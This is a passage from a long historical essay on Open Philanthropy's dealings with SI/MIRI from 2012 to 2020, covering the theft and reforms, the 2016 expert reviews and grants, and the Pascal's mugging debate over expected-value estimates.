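Muehlhauser replied that cognitive scientists do not use "rationality" to mean worldly success. One reader similarly argued that a rational person succeeds at their own goals, whether or not society admires them. The correction is fair, but SI's own goals required money, talented staff and influence over other researchers, so the things Karnofsky looked for were still relevant. Muehlhauser still thought that SI's staff were more rational than most people. He admitted that they, himself included, had often overestimated how rational they were, and that SI's leaders had often run the organisation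 irrationally.

Karnofsky also thought SI spent most of its time on things other than AI or Friendliness theory. In early 2011, for example, Yudkowsky was turning the Sequences into two books on rationality. The visiting fellows were working on models of friendliness, but also on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans have seen no sign of aliens. Muehlhauser answered that SI had to build a movement first. He said a Friendly AI team would need at least a few million dollars a year and enough gifted mathematicians who cared about the problem, and that until recently SI had neither.

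Karnofsky's most concrete complaint was about the theft of $118,803 from SI, about 22% of its $541,080 budget for the year. He dated the theft to 2009, as did Muehlhauser in his July reply, though Muehlhauser had dated it to 2010 in a May comment. Karnofsky thought a theft this large in such a small organisation showed a major failure of hiring, internal controls or both. He had also seen no satisfactory public statement from SI about what had happened or the status of the legal case.

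Muehlhauser agreed that SI had hardly monitored its funds. SI had since combined its bank accounts, and three or four people checked them regularly. It had won court judgments, on terms agreed with the other side, to recover much of the money and was seeking the rest. A reader's friend who was studying accounting said he would never give to a charity without an outside audit, which SI did not have. Muehlhauser replied that SI was hiring a bookkeeper to get its books ready for an audit.

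The theft clearly reflected bad management, but SI's response was fairly honest. Muehlhauser knew of another charity that had lost more and told nobody. An SI representative wrote that the board had expected donors to punish it for reporting the theft but reported it anyway, partly because it owed them the truth.

### Would SI have done better with less money?

Karnofsky thought donors would probably serve SI's mission better by withholding their money. He mentioned "incentive effects" but didn't explain them; presumably he meant that an organisation has little reason to improve if its supporters will pay whatever it does, and that money set aside for a better group might encourage someone to start one. He also believed that SI's work on Friendliness would increase the danger if it had any effect. He warned that people tend to judge an unproven charity by comparing it with charities they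 have heard of, which are mostly the effective ones. Still, he did not want to cut SI off completely, and he found the case for giving it some money stronger than the case for giving it as much as it already had.

Muehlhauser thought it would be easier to reform SI than to replace it, because it had already attracted donors, attention and talented people. He admitted that it also had a bad reputation, which a new organisation would not have. He said that if somebody started a group that was just as flexible and more effective, SI should probably close and try to pass its donors and best staff on to that group. He also warned that the charity administering a donor-advised fund can legally ignore the donor's wishes.

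In the comments under Karnofsky's essay, Muehlhauser listed what had changed since September 2011, when he and a new development director joined. The list had about 20 entries, including these:

| Before September 2011 | By May 2012 |
|---|---|
| SI had no strategic plan. | The board had approved one. |
| It had no working donor database. | It had a comprehensive one. |
| It had published very few peer-reviewed papers. | It expected to publish more in 2012 than in all past years combined. |
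| It ignored its accountant's recommendations. | It was adopting them and looking for a bookkeeper. |
| It barely tracked the cost of major projects. | The board could see the costs in a spreadsheet. |

Muehlhauser did not think this made SI look great. He thought it was "finally reaching a 'basic' level of organizational function".

Yudkowsky then argued that SI could not have made these improvements without more funding than in previous years. If true, this would have been a good answer to Karnofsky's advice, but his colleague Muehlhauser disagreed. Muehlhauser wrote that many of the reforms had cost very little, and that he had drawn up the list of research problems in 16 hours. Others had cost less than things SI had already paid for, such as apartments in downtown Berkeley for visiting fellows.

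Yudkowsky answered that the money had paid for Muehlhauser and other staff, and for "trying things until something worked". Muehlhauser was not persuaded. He had no management experience, and had solved almost every problem by reading what experts recommended, consulting people who had solved it before and doing what they said. When he phoned SI's advisers after becoming director, most told him nobody from the institute had ever asked them for advice. Many of the reforms came directly from a beginner's guide to running a non-profit. He concluded that the barrier had often been "a gap in general rationality", not a lack of money.

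This is more damaging to SI than anything Karnofsky wrote, because SI's own director is admitting to the fault that SI was proudest of having avoided. Muehlhauser added that when he was an intern in April 2011, he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate. One commenter was more forgiving, having seen the Wikimedia Foundation and other non-profits take years to learn the same lessons. That makes SI a fairly normal non-profit, but being normal was not the reason its supporters gave for funding it.

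Muehlhauser now thought SI needed more money, since it had fixed the problems that were cheap to fix and wanted to recruit researchers. The case for donating was therefore better in 2012 than in 2010, but it depended on Muehlhauser, who had been in charge for only six months. Karnofsky had a generally positive impression of him and expected some improvement, but said the new leadership had not been there long enough for him to judge it.

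### A quarter of the space, and a bigger mission

SI's official reply, submitted by Muehlhauser, consisted of his July post, his comment on the reforms and Yudkowsky's post on tool AI. Together they came to about 13,940 words, or 28% of the 50,000 Karnofsky had promised to read.

Some readers found SI's reply thin, though SI had reason to keep it short because Karnofsky had warned it not to waste his time. The reply often referred readers to papers and posts that SI had not yet written, including a series by Yudkowsky on open problems in Friendly AI. One reader found it unsettling that the work was still at an early stage after more than a decade.

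Karnofsky replied to Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky that SI's mission could mean several different things. If SI only wanted to work out how to design a safe utility function without trial and error, it could show fairly easily which other groups, if any, were doing the same. The broader the mission, he wrote, the more impressive the organisation and its team had to be.

Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser answered the objections to Friendliness theory by saying that SI existed to host experts on the whole problem of AI risk, who would use whatever methods worked. This broader mission was easier to defend, but it made the case for the team harder, because SI now had to show that its people could judge almost every question about the future of AI.

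A reader asked Karnofsky to describe an organisation that would be good enough for the broadest version of the mission, and to say how likely one was to appear within five or ten years if many of SI's donors put their money into donor-advised funds. The second question mattered because waiting is only worthwhile if something better turns up. By 2016 Open Philanthropy did have other AI safety research to support, though SI's donors could hardly have relied on that in 2012.

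### The strategy meeting of October 2013

By the time Karnofsky met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser on 27 October 2013, MIRI had addressed one of his complaints by turning to technical research and leaving rationality training to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). Karnofsky now wanted to know whether this research would help and whether MIRI was recruiting the right people to do it. Amodei and Steinhardt joined him, and MIRI (2014) later published a list of the two sides' disagreements.

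Karnofsky told Yudkowsky that the problem was too hard for him and a small team he had trained. In Open Philanthropy's transcript, Karnofsky said the problem had to become an academic field like string theory, with many brilliant people working on it independently. Yudkowsky said he would find this more attractive if he could see how everyone could learn to build a Friendly AI without somebody building an unfriendly one five years earlier.

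They also disagreed about why academics weren't already working on the problem. Karnofsky thought academics mainly lacked "cause neutrality", the habit of choosing a problem because it matters most. He expected them to do well if something else got them interested. Yudkowsky thought they also lacked about five other things but named only one, the habit of attacking one's own ideas, as cryptographers do. Steinhardt replied that his academic adviser yelled at him for not criticising his own ideas enough.

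Amodei pointed out that Yudkowsky's argument was circular, because all his evidence that others lacked these skills came from Friendly AI, a subject few academics had thought about seriously. Amodei asked for an example from another field in which Yudkowsky had the skills and others didn't, and Yudkowsky did not give one. He said he wasn't claiming to be special and had only observed that people kept proposing designs for Friendly AI without asking how those designs could fail.

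This was much the same dispute as the one over SI's rationality, and another exchange suggested that outside expertise was rather important. Yudkowsky said that neural networks were still around, "but they lost, right?" Steinhardt told him that they were the hottest thing in the field. Yudkowsky distinguished the older networks from newer ones called deep belief networks, which Steinhardt considered the same thing under a new name. A year earlier, a neural network had won the best-known image-recognition contest by a wide margin. An institute that wanted to prepare the world for AI should have had someone on its staff who followed neural networks closely.

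The meeting also raised doubts about how relevant MIRI's research was. One of its main topics was the "Löbian obstacle", a mathematical difficulty that arises when a program tries to trust the reasoning of a successor at least as powerful as itself. Yudkowsky explained that the obstacle might never come up in a real AI. MIRI worked on it because it was precise enough for outsiders to start on, and because the work might lead to insights about programs that reason about themselves. That was a sensible way to attract mathematicians, but MIRI could solve the problem without making any real AI safer.

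Karnofsky and Amodei expected it to be fairly easy to get people to do useful work on safety, while Yudkowsky expected it to be hard. Many researchers at universities, companies and government institutes now work on AI safety, so Karnofsky and Amodei were more nearly right about recruitment. Yudkowsky also worried that the researchers would not finish in time, and it is too early to tell whether he was right.

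### The review and grant of 2016

Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI in August 2016 (Good Ventures, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support*, 2016). The grant was $500,000 for one year, which equaled SI's annual spending when Karnofsky interviewed its staff. MIRI (2016) said this was the largest grant it had received so far and its second-largest single contribution.

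Open Philanthropy had found MIRI so hard to evaluate that it organised an unusually thorough review. MIRI submitted five papers or results from the previous 18 months. Four were about logical uncertainty, or how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to check. For example, a reasoner that has not calculated the billionth digit of pi should assign a probability of about 10% that it is a seven. The other paper was about how a program can reason reliably about programs like itself. All five belonged to MIRI's "Agent Foundations" agenda, its highly theoretical research on how to design reliable reasoning systems.

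The review had four parts:

1. Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers read each of the four written papers. The advisers were Amodei, Steinhardt, Paul Christiano and Christopher Olah.
2. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student acted as outside reviewers.
3. Daniel Dewey, who ran the AI programme, and Christiano reviewed the fifth result, which MIRI had presented in person but not yet written up. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research.
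4. Dewey, Karnofsky, Nick Beckstead and the advisers met for a day to compare their impressions.

Two of the advisers had argued with Yudkowsky in 2013 and were unlikely to be neutral. Christiano, who had worked with MIRI, tended to be the most optimistic about its research. But the outside reviewers broadly agreed with the advisers about the technical quality. Both groups found the work nontrivial but unimpressive, apart from mixed opinions of one paper and praise for another, on programs that reason about programs like themselves. The outside reviewer of the praised paper thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it.

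Open Philanthropy summarised its advisers' view of the five results as roughly the amount of work an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision, and said that a supervised student would do substantially better. MIRI was then spending about $2 million a year. The comparison is a little unfair, because Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff, to see what an extra employee might add, and had avoided older work that might have involved Christiano. Even so, MIRI had chosen these results as particularly noteworthy.

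The advisers also generally doubted that solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial for reducing the risks of AI. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if developers used deep learning to build transformative AI within 20 years. Transformative AI is Open Philanthropy's term for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Ten of those 20 years have now passed, and today's large language models are built with deep learning, so this part of the assessment looks more damaging now than it did in 2016.

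MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If MIRI was right, the bad reviews were weak evidence that its research was poor. For example, if reviewers are unimpressed by 90% of poor research and 70% of good research, a bad review raises the probability that the research is poor only from 50% to about 56%. But if expert reviewers can't tell good research from bad, donors can't either, and Karnofsky had been complaining since 2011 that nobody could test SI's work.

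Open Philanthropy published most of the reviews of the three finished papers in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, MIRI's director, Soares (2016), welcomed them as a very valuable record of what experts thought. SI had been much less open to this kind of test in 2011.

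After the review, Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It gave the smaller sum for several reasons:

- It was unsure of its own assessment, because few people were qualified to judge the work.
- MIRI might draw more people into AI safety and encourage them to try different approaches.
- Some of its staff had started a new research programme on machine learning, which might turn out better.
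- It had described the value alignment problem, the problem of giving AI goals that match what people intend, in depth as early as 2001, when very few others paid attention to it.
- It had helped other useful researchers and organisations to get started, including CFAR.
- Its senior staff had spent a lot of time on the review, and Open Philanthropy thought they deserved some payment for it.

The advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI should receive some funding for its early work on value alignment. This partly vindicates SI against the 2012 essay, in which Karnofsky complained that SI spent its time on writing and outreach when it should have been developing theory. Four years later, his own organisation valued what that writing and outreach had achieved, though it was unconvinced by the theory.

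Open Philanthropy still had reservations about how MIRI communicated. It believed that MIRI's idiosyncratic and undiplomatic style had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of value alignment, or afraid of being associated with MIRI. It also mentioned unprofessional behaviour by staff, and noted that only one recently hired researcher had much practical experience of machine learning. But it did not list bookkeeping, financial controls or day-to-day management, which had been among the worst problems in 2012.

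### Larger grants, similar doubts

Open Philanthropy had planned to review MIRI in depth again after two years and to ask for a stronger case before renewing its support. But it acted sooner than planned, and in October 2017 it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years ($1.25 million a year), aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

The main reason was a very positive review by one machine-learning researcher, which Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) describes. The review was of "logical induction", the result that MIRI had not yet written up in 2016. It is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them over time. The reviewer was interested in AI safety and was generally regarded as outstanding within machine learning. Open Philanthropy had never before found anyone with comparable qualifications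 who was so excited about MIRI's technical work. The review was close to the impressive endorsement that Karnofsky had wanted since 2011, although the reviewer remained anonymous.

One enthusiastic review is weak evidence against the views of a dozen reviewers, and Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of MIRI's research after weighing its advisers' opinions. It had become more confident only that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. By then it had also made other grants in AI safety, so it worried less that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement of MIRI's approach.

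From 2019, a committee set the grant amounts by combining its members' judgments. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) records $2,652,500 over two years, including money added that November. MIRI then received another $7,703,750 over two years. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* (2020) dates this grant to February 2020.

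| Award date | Amount | Period | What decided the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | Respect for past work, and strong reservations about the research |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | The review of logical induction, and less worry about appearing to endorse MIRI |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | The committee's combined judgment |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | The committee's combined judgment |

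These grants add up to $14,606,250. Open Philanthropy also gave MIRI $150,000 for a project to retrain people for work in AI safety.

Good Ventures lists only $6,243,750 for 2020. The remaining $1.46 million was to come through a partnership with Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Open Philanthropy later dropped the partnership, and other funders supplied the money (MIRI 2020). MIRI expected the 2020 grant and the rest of the 2019 grant to provide $4.38 million a year, about 60% of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021. Open Philanthropy was now funding research on the scale SI had described in the 2011 interview, when it said that a Friendly AI project might one day cost several million dollars a year.

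Karnofsky's organisation reversed its decision not to fund MIRI, but only softened its verdict on it. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2019, and again when it made the 2020 grant, that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had before. MIRI was better managed, one respected expert admired some of its work, and Open Philanthropy gave it credit for warning early about the risks of AI. But in its published explanations, Open Philanthropy never withdrew its doubts about whether the research would make AI safer. Since 2016 it had been willing to fund MIRI on the chance that it was wrong about the organisation. It raised the grant in 2017 largely because the review of logical induction made that chance seem greater, and because it worried less about seeming to endorse MIRI. On its grant pages, it gave no reason for the 2019 and 2020 amounts beyond the committee's judgment.

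### What MIRI does now

MIRI has since moved towards policy and tries to persuade people to cooperate in halting AI progress. In the EA Forum discussion of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), one reader asked how confident MIRI was that a foundational research organisation could make a difference in policy. Another asked whether it should put more effort into enhancing human intelligence instead. MIRI still asks individual donors for support, as SI did in 2012, and ran a public fundraiser in 2025. Donors now have to judge how well MIRI can persuade governments and the public, and the 2016 reviews of its mathematics are little help with that.

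## Does a tiny chance of an enormous benefit justify a donation?

Open Philanthropy funded MIRI partly in case its own low opinion of the research was wrong. That reasoning sounds a little like an argument Karnofsky had often heard from SI's supporters and always rejected. When he said he disagreed with SI's strategy and wasn't impressed by the organisation, they answered that the goal was so important that SI would be a good investment even with a tiny probability of success. For some time he thought this was his main disagreement with most of them.

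The argument for donating depends on expected value, which is the size of a benefit multiplied by its probability. About seven billion people were alive in 2012. An organisation with a one-in-a-million chance of preventing their deaths would save 7,000 lives in expectation, and far more if a donor also counted everyone who might be born later.

### The mugger's offer

In 2012 Karnofsky called this argument a form of "Pascal's mugging". The name comes from Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to harm a huge number of people if he doesn't get it. The victim is almost sure the stranger is lying. But the stranger can name any number of people, and for any fixed probability above zero that the threat is real, some number is large enough to make paying the better bet.

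Yudkowsky's number was 3^^^^3. In this notation, 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents made of 7.6 trillion 3s. 3^^^^3 is vastly larger still. Some formal theories of reasoning give a hypothesis a lower probability if it takes longer to describe. That doesn't help the victim much, because a few extra symbols make the threat only slightly less probable but enormously larger.

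SI's leaders rejected the argument too, as Karnofsky pointed out in his essay. Yudkowsky had told his colleagues to stop using it. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of a 2011 GiveWell post, he wrote that people who "can't argue for a medium probability of a large impact" shouldn't bother. He thought multiplying a tiny probability by a huge benefit was a way to shut down debate, and that listeners were right to be suspicious of it. He argued instead that smarter-than-human AI would probably have an extremely large impact and that people could do something about it.

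One reader asked what this meant for donors who agreed about the danger but thought SI had little chance of success. Yudkowsky answered that they should find the most competent people working on the problem and gamble on them. This is close to the argument he had just rejected, though he considered the danger itself probable. Another reader complained that Yudkowsky had never given a probability that SI would succeed, despite several requests.

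### Weighing an estimate by its reliability

Karnofsky had set out his objection in August 2011, in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)*. He argued against making a rough estimate of how much good a charity does per dollar and then treating it as the charity's expected value. People who did this often admitted that their estimates were unreliable, but said they were as likely to be too low as too high.

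He began by observing that most people would trust a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars more than one with three reviews averaging 5 stars. BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, adjusted for small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer, all at the site's average of 3.66. With the same ten reviews added, the first restaurant would score about 4.70 and the second about 3.97.

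Karnofsky wanted to treat charities in the same way. A donor starts with a prior, a belief about how much good such actions usually do, and then moves towards the new estimate by an amount that depends on its reliability. Amodei worked out the mathematics. If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve), the adjusted value is

(m/s² + X/e²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/e²)

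Here m is the mean of the prior and s is its standard deviation, a measure of spread. X is the new estimate and e is the standard deviation of its error. The formula weights m and X in proportion to their precision, which is 1/s² for m and 1/e² for X.

Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and somebody estimates that a charity is worth 10. If the estimate's standard error is also 1, the prior and the estimate count equally, and the adjusted value is 5. If the standard error is only 0.1, the adjusted value is 9.9, so the donor can take the estimate almost literally. If it is 10, the adjusted value is about 0.1, so the estimate tells the donor almost nothing.

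A donor who picks the charity with the highest estimate is likely to be disappointed, even if the estimates are unbiased, because a charity can rank first partly through a lucky error in its estimate. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) discusses this effect, which Smith and Winkler described formally in 2006. If ten charities are equally good and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will on average be about 1.5 too high.

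### Why a bigger claim can count for less

Karnofsky then applied the formula to the mugger. He supposed that an estimate of X was so rough that the true value could easily be 0 or 2X, so he set the standard deviation of its error to X. With the same prior, the adjusted value becomes X/(1 + X²).

The table compares this with a simpler method that Karnofsky opposed, in which a donor assumes the estimate is 99.99% likely to be worthless and multiplies it by 0.0001.

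| Claimed value X | Value after a flat 99.99% discount | Value after Karnofsky's adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00005 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.099 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.000001 |

When the claim becomes ten times as large, so does its error, and its precision falls to a hundredth. The donor's weight on the claim shrinks about a hundredfold while the claim grows only tenfold, so their product falls to about a tenth, and the mugger can't win by naming a larger number. Karnofsky liked this result because he thought a threat to harm one person should carry more weight than a threat to harm 100, and much more than a threat to harm 3^^^3.

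He wrote that the adjusted value falls as X rises, but this is true only when X is above 1. He also wrote that his adjustment was much larger than the 99.99% discount, which is true only when X is above about 100. Neither slip affects the mugger example, because the mugger claims an X far above 100.

More evidence can make a large claim credible. If ten independent estimates all give a value of 10, each with an error of 10, the adjusted value rises from 0.1 to 0.9. With 100 such estimates, it reaches 5. Karnofsky therefore put much more weight on conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis supported. In November 2011, he extended the argument to comparisons between charities, in GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*.

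Karnofsky did not expect anyone to evaluate charities with this formula. He thought that people could rarely write down a reasonable prior, and that his own intuition took in more information than any formula he could defend. He also wrote that he trusted his intuitions more than the mathematics, and would probably still object to taking rough estimates literally if the mathematics turned out to be flawed. This reliance on intuition makes his position hard to test, though he was honest about it.

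### How much depends on the assumptions?

A larger estimate ends up with a lower adjusted value only if its error grows quickly enough with the estimate. If the error stays at 10, an estimate of X has an adjusted value of X/101, which keeps rising with X. A reader of *Maximizing Cost-Effectiveness via Critical Inquiry* on LessWrong objected that the prior already makes high values improbable, so a larger error for high estimates looked like an extra fudge factor. The reader also saw no obvious reason for the error to grow in proportion to the estimate.

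Larger claims eventually count for less if the error in an estimate X grows faster than the square root of X. Error that grows in proportion to X meets this condition, and it arises naturally when someone multiplies an uncertain probability by a known number of lives, because doubling the number of lives doubles both the estimate and its error. Proportional growth is therefore a fairly safe assumption for the kind of argument Karnofsky was criticising.

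His other assumption, that the prior is a normal distribution, is much harder to defend. A normal distribution has thin tails, so it gives extreme values almost no probability. Steven Kaas made this his main objection in his reply, *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (Kaas, 2013). MIRI paid for the work, and Karnofsky commented on it.

Kaas noted that under Karnofsky's prior, a value of 10 is about e^50 (roughly 5 × 10^21) times less likely than a value of 0. To show how extreme this is, he imagined a magic coin that always lands heads if a donation can protect an enormous future, and is otherwise fair. Each head doubles the odds that the donation can do this, so it would take more than 70 heads in a row to overcome the prior. Kaas suspected that most people would change their minds sooner, which would mean their real prior is less extreme than the formula's.

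A normal prior would also have predicted badly for ordinary charity. Carl Shulman, a researcher Kaas quoted, pointed out that vaccines in poor countries save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical lifesaving spending in rich ones. Under a normal distribution, a charity's chance of being seven standard deviations above the median is about one in hundreds of billions, yet donors have found charities that are enormously better than typical ones.

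Shulman called another odd consequence the "charity doomsday argument". If humanity has a long future, some past work, such as tracking dangerous asteroids, was immensely valuable for its cost. A prior under which almost no charity can be that valuable therefore implies that humanity almost certainly has no long future. A bell curve of charities is not a sound basis for that conclusion.

Karnofsky had said that his argument also worked with a log-normal prior, where the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve, which allows much larger values. Kaas accepted that such a prior could justify a large adjustment, but argued that it would be smaller than Karnofsky's graphs suggested. If the logarithm has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the middle value is 1 but the average is 1.65, because the few very large values raise it. Toby Ord, a philosopher and co-founder of the charity evaluator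 Giving What We Can, commented on the original GiveWell post that neither a normal nor a log-normal prior was right for the mugger.

### What happens with a fat-tailed prior

Kaas then tried a prior with fatter tails. He measured charities by lives saved per million dollars and assumed every charity saves at least 10. Under this prior, the proportion that save at least X lives is (10/X)^1.5. One charity in 1,000 saves at least 1,000 lives, roughly what a very good aid charity might claim. One in a million saves at least 100,000, the sort of claim people make for reducing existential risk.

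So the second claim is 100 times as large but 1,000 times as rare, and before looking at any evidence, a donor should still discount it more heavily. But the donor doesn't need to be sure it's true. If careful research narrows a million charities down to 100, one of which saves 100,000 lives, a random choice from that list will save at least 1,000 lives on average, which matches the aid charity. Kaas thought donors could do this, because most of the million are obviously not candidates and donors already manage to pick out the best aid charity in 1,000.

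Karnofsky's result no longer holds if the tails are fatter still. If the proportion saving at least X were (10/X)^0.5, a claim 100 times as large would be only 10 times as rare. It would count for about 10 times as much, even if its error grew in proportion to its size. The mugger could again make paying him seem worthwhile by naming a large enough number.

Karnofsky agreed that the crucial issue was whether the prior probability of an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises. He expected any prior for which it doesn't to produce strange and problematic results. Kaas objected that people should derive probabilities from a model of the world, not choose them because they lead to reasonable-sounding decisions. This is a good objection, because Karnofsky had no independent evidence that the prior's tails were thin enough, though Kaas had no evidence for a particular fat-tailed prior either.

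Karnofsky and Kaas disagreed less in practice than the title of Kaas's reply suggests. Karnofsky answered that he agreed with the title and always had. He objected only to a charity that relied on the size of the stakes without offering a strong argument that it could make a difference. Kaas agreed that donors shouldn't simply support the first charity that names a large enough number. He also wrote that MIRI wasn't gambling on a tiny chance that its work would be relevant.

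### The conversation of January 2014

Karnofsky discussed this with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser on 16 January 2014, three months after their meeting about MIRI's strategy. In the transcript, *Conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014), Yudkowsky asked where Karnofsky got "the Pascal's mugging thing" from. Karnofsky answered that it came from conversations with MIRI's supporters, which always ended with "if there's even a chance…".

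Muehlhauser had found a real case of someone on LessWrong who donated to MIRI because of a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit. In the talk, Anna Salamon, who worked at MIRI, gave a rough calculation of the value of research on AI risk and estimated that it would save eight lives per dollar. Muehlhauser said that she no longer considered the argument robust.

Karnofsky was particularly annoyed by people who said that because they had no idea whether something would happen, they had to give it a probability of at least one in 1,000. Yudkowsky agreed that this was wrong and said he had tried to explain why. If there were 2,000 possible disasters, only one of which could happen, giving each a probability of at least one in 1,000 would make the total at least 200%, when it cannot exceed 100%.

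They also discussed *Astronomical Waste*, a short essay in which Nick Bostrom concludes that people who want to do the most good should minimise existential risk. Karnofsky complained that it didn't address whether other people were already working on the problem, and that its readers jumped from the size of the future to a choice of charity. Yudkowsky reread it over lunch and thought everything in it was correct, but he could see why they might all now wish that Bostrom had added a caveat. He endorsed Karnofsky's objection and suggested a joint statement.

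Yudkowsky also said that a sane world would at some point stop adding money to existential risk and give the next dollar to something like malaria nets. He guessed that about $10 million a year might be enough for the kind of AI research he wanted. Setting such a limit suggests that he didn't think the size of the stakes alone should decide where money goes.

Their real disagreement was about how well people can predict the future. Karnofsky thought attempts to plan a path to the far future had a bad record, while people who simply did good things had often helped civilisation in ways they hadn't foreseen. He also thought greater wealth and peace would free more people to notice unusual dangers, and gave MIRI's existence as an example. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser expected AI to break this pattern, and worried that economic growth would speed up AI development more than safety research. Karnofsky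 still thought a general AI would very probably be good.

In his 2016 Open Philanthropy account of how his views had changed, Karnofsky linked to this conversation as one that had changed his impression of MIRI. He now believed that key staff at MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute expected to argue for fairly high probabilities, though this might mean "at least 1%" or "at least 10%". He had already noted in 2012 that SI's leaders rejected the mugging argument, but he had met it so often among their supporters, some of whom he considered very intelligent, that he had treated it as typical of the whole community.

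The journalist Dylan Matthews made the same charge against the AI safety movement, criticising it for relying on an argument in which 10^54 future lives are at stake. If a donation lowers the risk of extinction by one part in 10^17, it saves 10^37 lives in expectation. If it lowers the risk by one part in 10^60, it saves a millionth of a life. Nobody can tell which case applies. Slate Star Codex replied that the movement generally agreed that such arguments were shaky, didn't depend on them, and didn't use them very often.

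### Did the 2016 case obey the 2011 rule?

When Karnofsky made AI risk a priority in 2016, he started from an estimate that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. People can take a chance that large seriously without a theory of Pascal's mugging. Most would want their government to prepare for a war or a pandemic that was 10% likely.

In 2011 Karnofsky said that the more action someone asked of him, the more evidence he required, and that he wanted several independent reasons for believing a surprising claim. On one reading, he had kept to that rule. By 2016 his staff had spent over two years investigating AI risk, and he had spoken to AI researchers as well as to MIRI's supporters. The argument had changed from "you can't prove that this won't happen" to "there are good reasons to think that this might well happen".

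On the other reading, the 10% figure is only the probability that transformative AI arrives, and the uncertain part of the calculation is whether a donation would prevent a disaster. Suppose, for illustration, that such an AI would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, that the whole field of AI safety would have a 1% chance of preventing it, and that one grant pays for 1% of the field's work. The grant then has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe. Its expected value could still be enormous, but the three assumed figures are guesses, and each could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Karnofsky had warned donors not to take this kind of estimate literally.

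A small probability is not a problem in itself. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, an EA Forum post, points out that people routinely insure against one-in-a-million risks or try to prevent them. The forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* compares work on existential risk with voting, where one person's vote is very unlikely to decide the result. It adds that people sometimes misuse the term for any case with high stakes, whatever the probability. Kaas had compared AI safety to medical research, in which most projects achieve little and a few discoveries produce most of the benefit.

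These comparisons answer the objection that the probability is too small, but not that it is unknown. Insurers can count past accidents and political scientists can study past elections, but nobody can count past attempts to make a superintelligence safe. In GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, Karnofsky went further than he had in 2011, arguing that people should give less weight to an estimate based on shaky reasoning even if its author has already tried to adjust for that. By this standard, a high expected value is not enough to justify a grant for AI safety.

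Tiny probabilities cause trouble even when people know them exactly. Suppose a donor can either save 1,000 people for certain or take a 99% chance of saving 10,000. Most people would probably take the gamble. Now suppose the donor is repeatedly offered similar trades, each of which cuts the current chance by 1% of its value and multiplies the number of lives by ten. After 2,000 trades, the chance of saving anyone is about two in a billion, and the donor is in much the same position as the mugger's victim. To avoid this, the donor has to refuse a trade at some point, and so accept that saving ten times as many lives is not worth a slightly lower chance of success.

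Putting an upper limit on how much value any outcome can have would avoid the problem, but then a donor close to the limit would hardly care about saving billions more people. Karnofsky's adjustment doesn't help, because it corrects for errors in an estimate and these probabilities contain none. A donor can decide about AI safety without solving this puzzle, as long as the chance of making a difference is closer to one in a million than to the mugger's odds.

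Karnofsky set two requirements in his 2011 post, and his 2016 case met only one. He had said that enormous stakes can't make up for a missing argument, and in 2016 he did have an argument that the danger was reasonably likely. But he had also preferred strong evidence that a donation does a lot of good to weak evidence that it does far more. A grant for AI safety goes against that preference, because nobody could show that the research would work. He acknowledged the change in his 2016 account, writing that he had become more positive about high-risk, long-term projects and that this had affected how he thought about AI.

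## What changed Karnofsky's mind between 2012 and 2016?

Karnofsky's greater tolerance for risky, long-term projects was one of several changes in his views, and he didn't think it was the main reason he changed his mind about AI risk. In an account that Open Philanthropy published in September 2016, the change he ranked first was in how he explained AI experts' silence about SI's worries. In 2012 he thought the experts probably had strong arguments against those worries and hadn't bothered to state them. By early 2015 he thought they had never really looked into the worries.

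The interviews, posts and reports that GiveWell and Open Philanthropy published throughout these years mostly support his account. Some of his errors are minor. He says he attended the Singularity Summit in 2011, but links to a post by GiveWell (2010) in which he was planning to attend the 2010 one. He also recalls that his 2012 essay left out one reason for distrusting SI, that its staff thought they might build an AGI themselves, well before anyone else. The essay did mention this ambition, in a parenthesis. The older documents also reveal errors in his order of events, which matter more.

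### Why were the experts silent?

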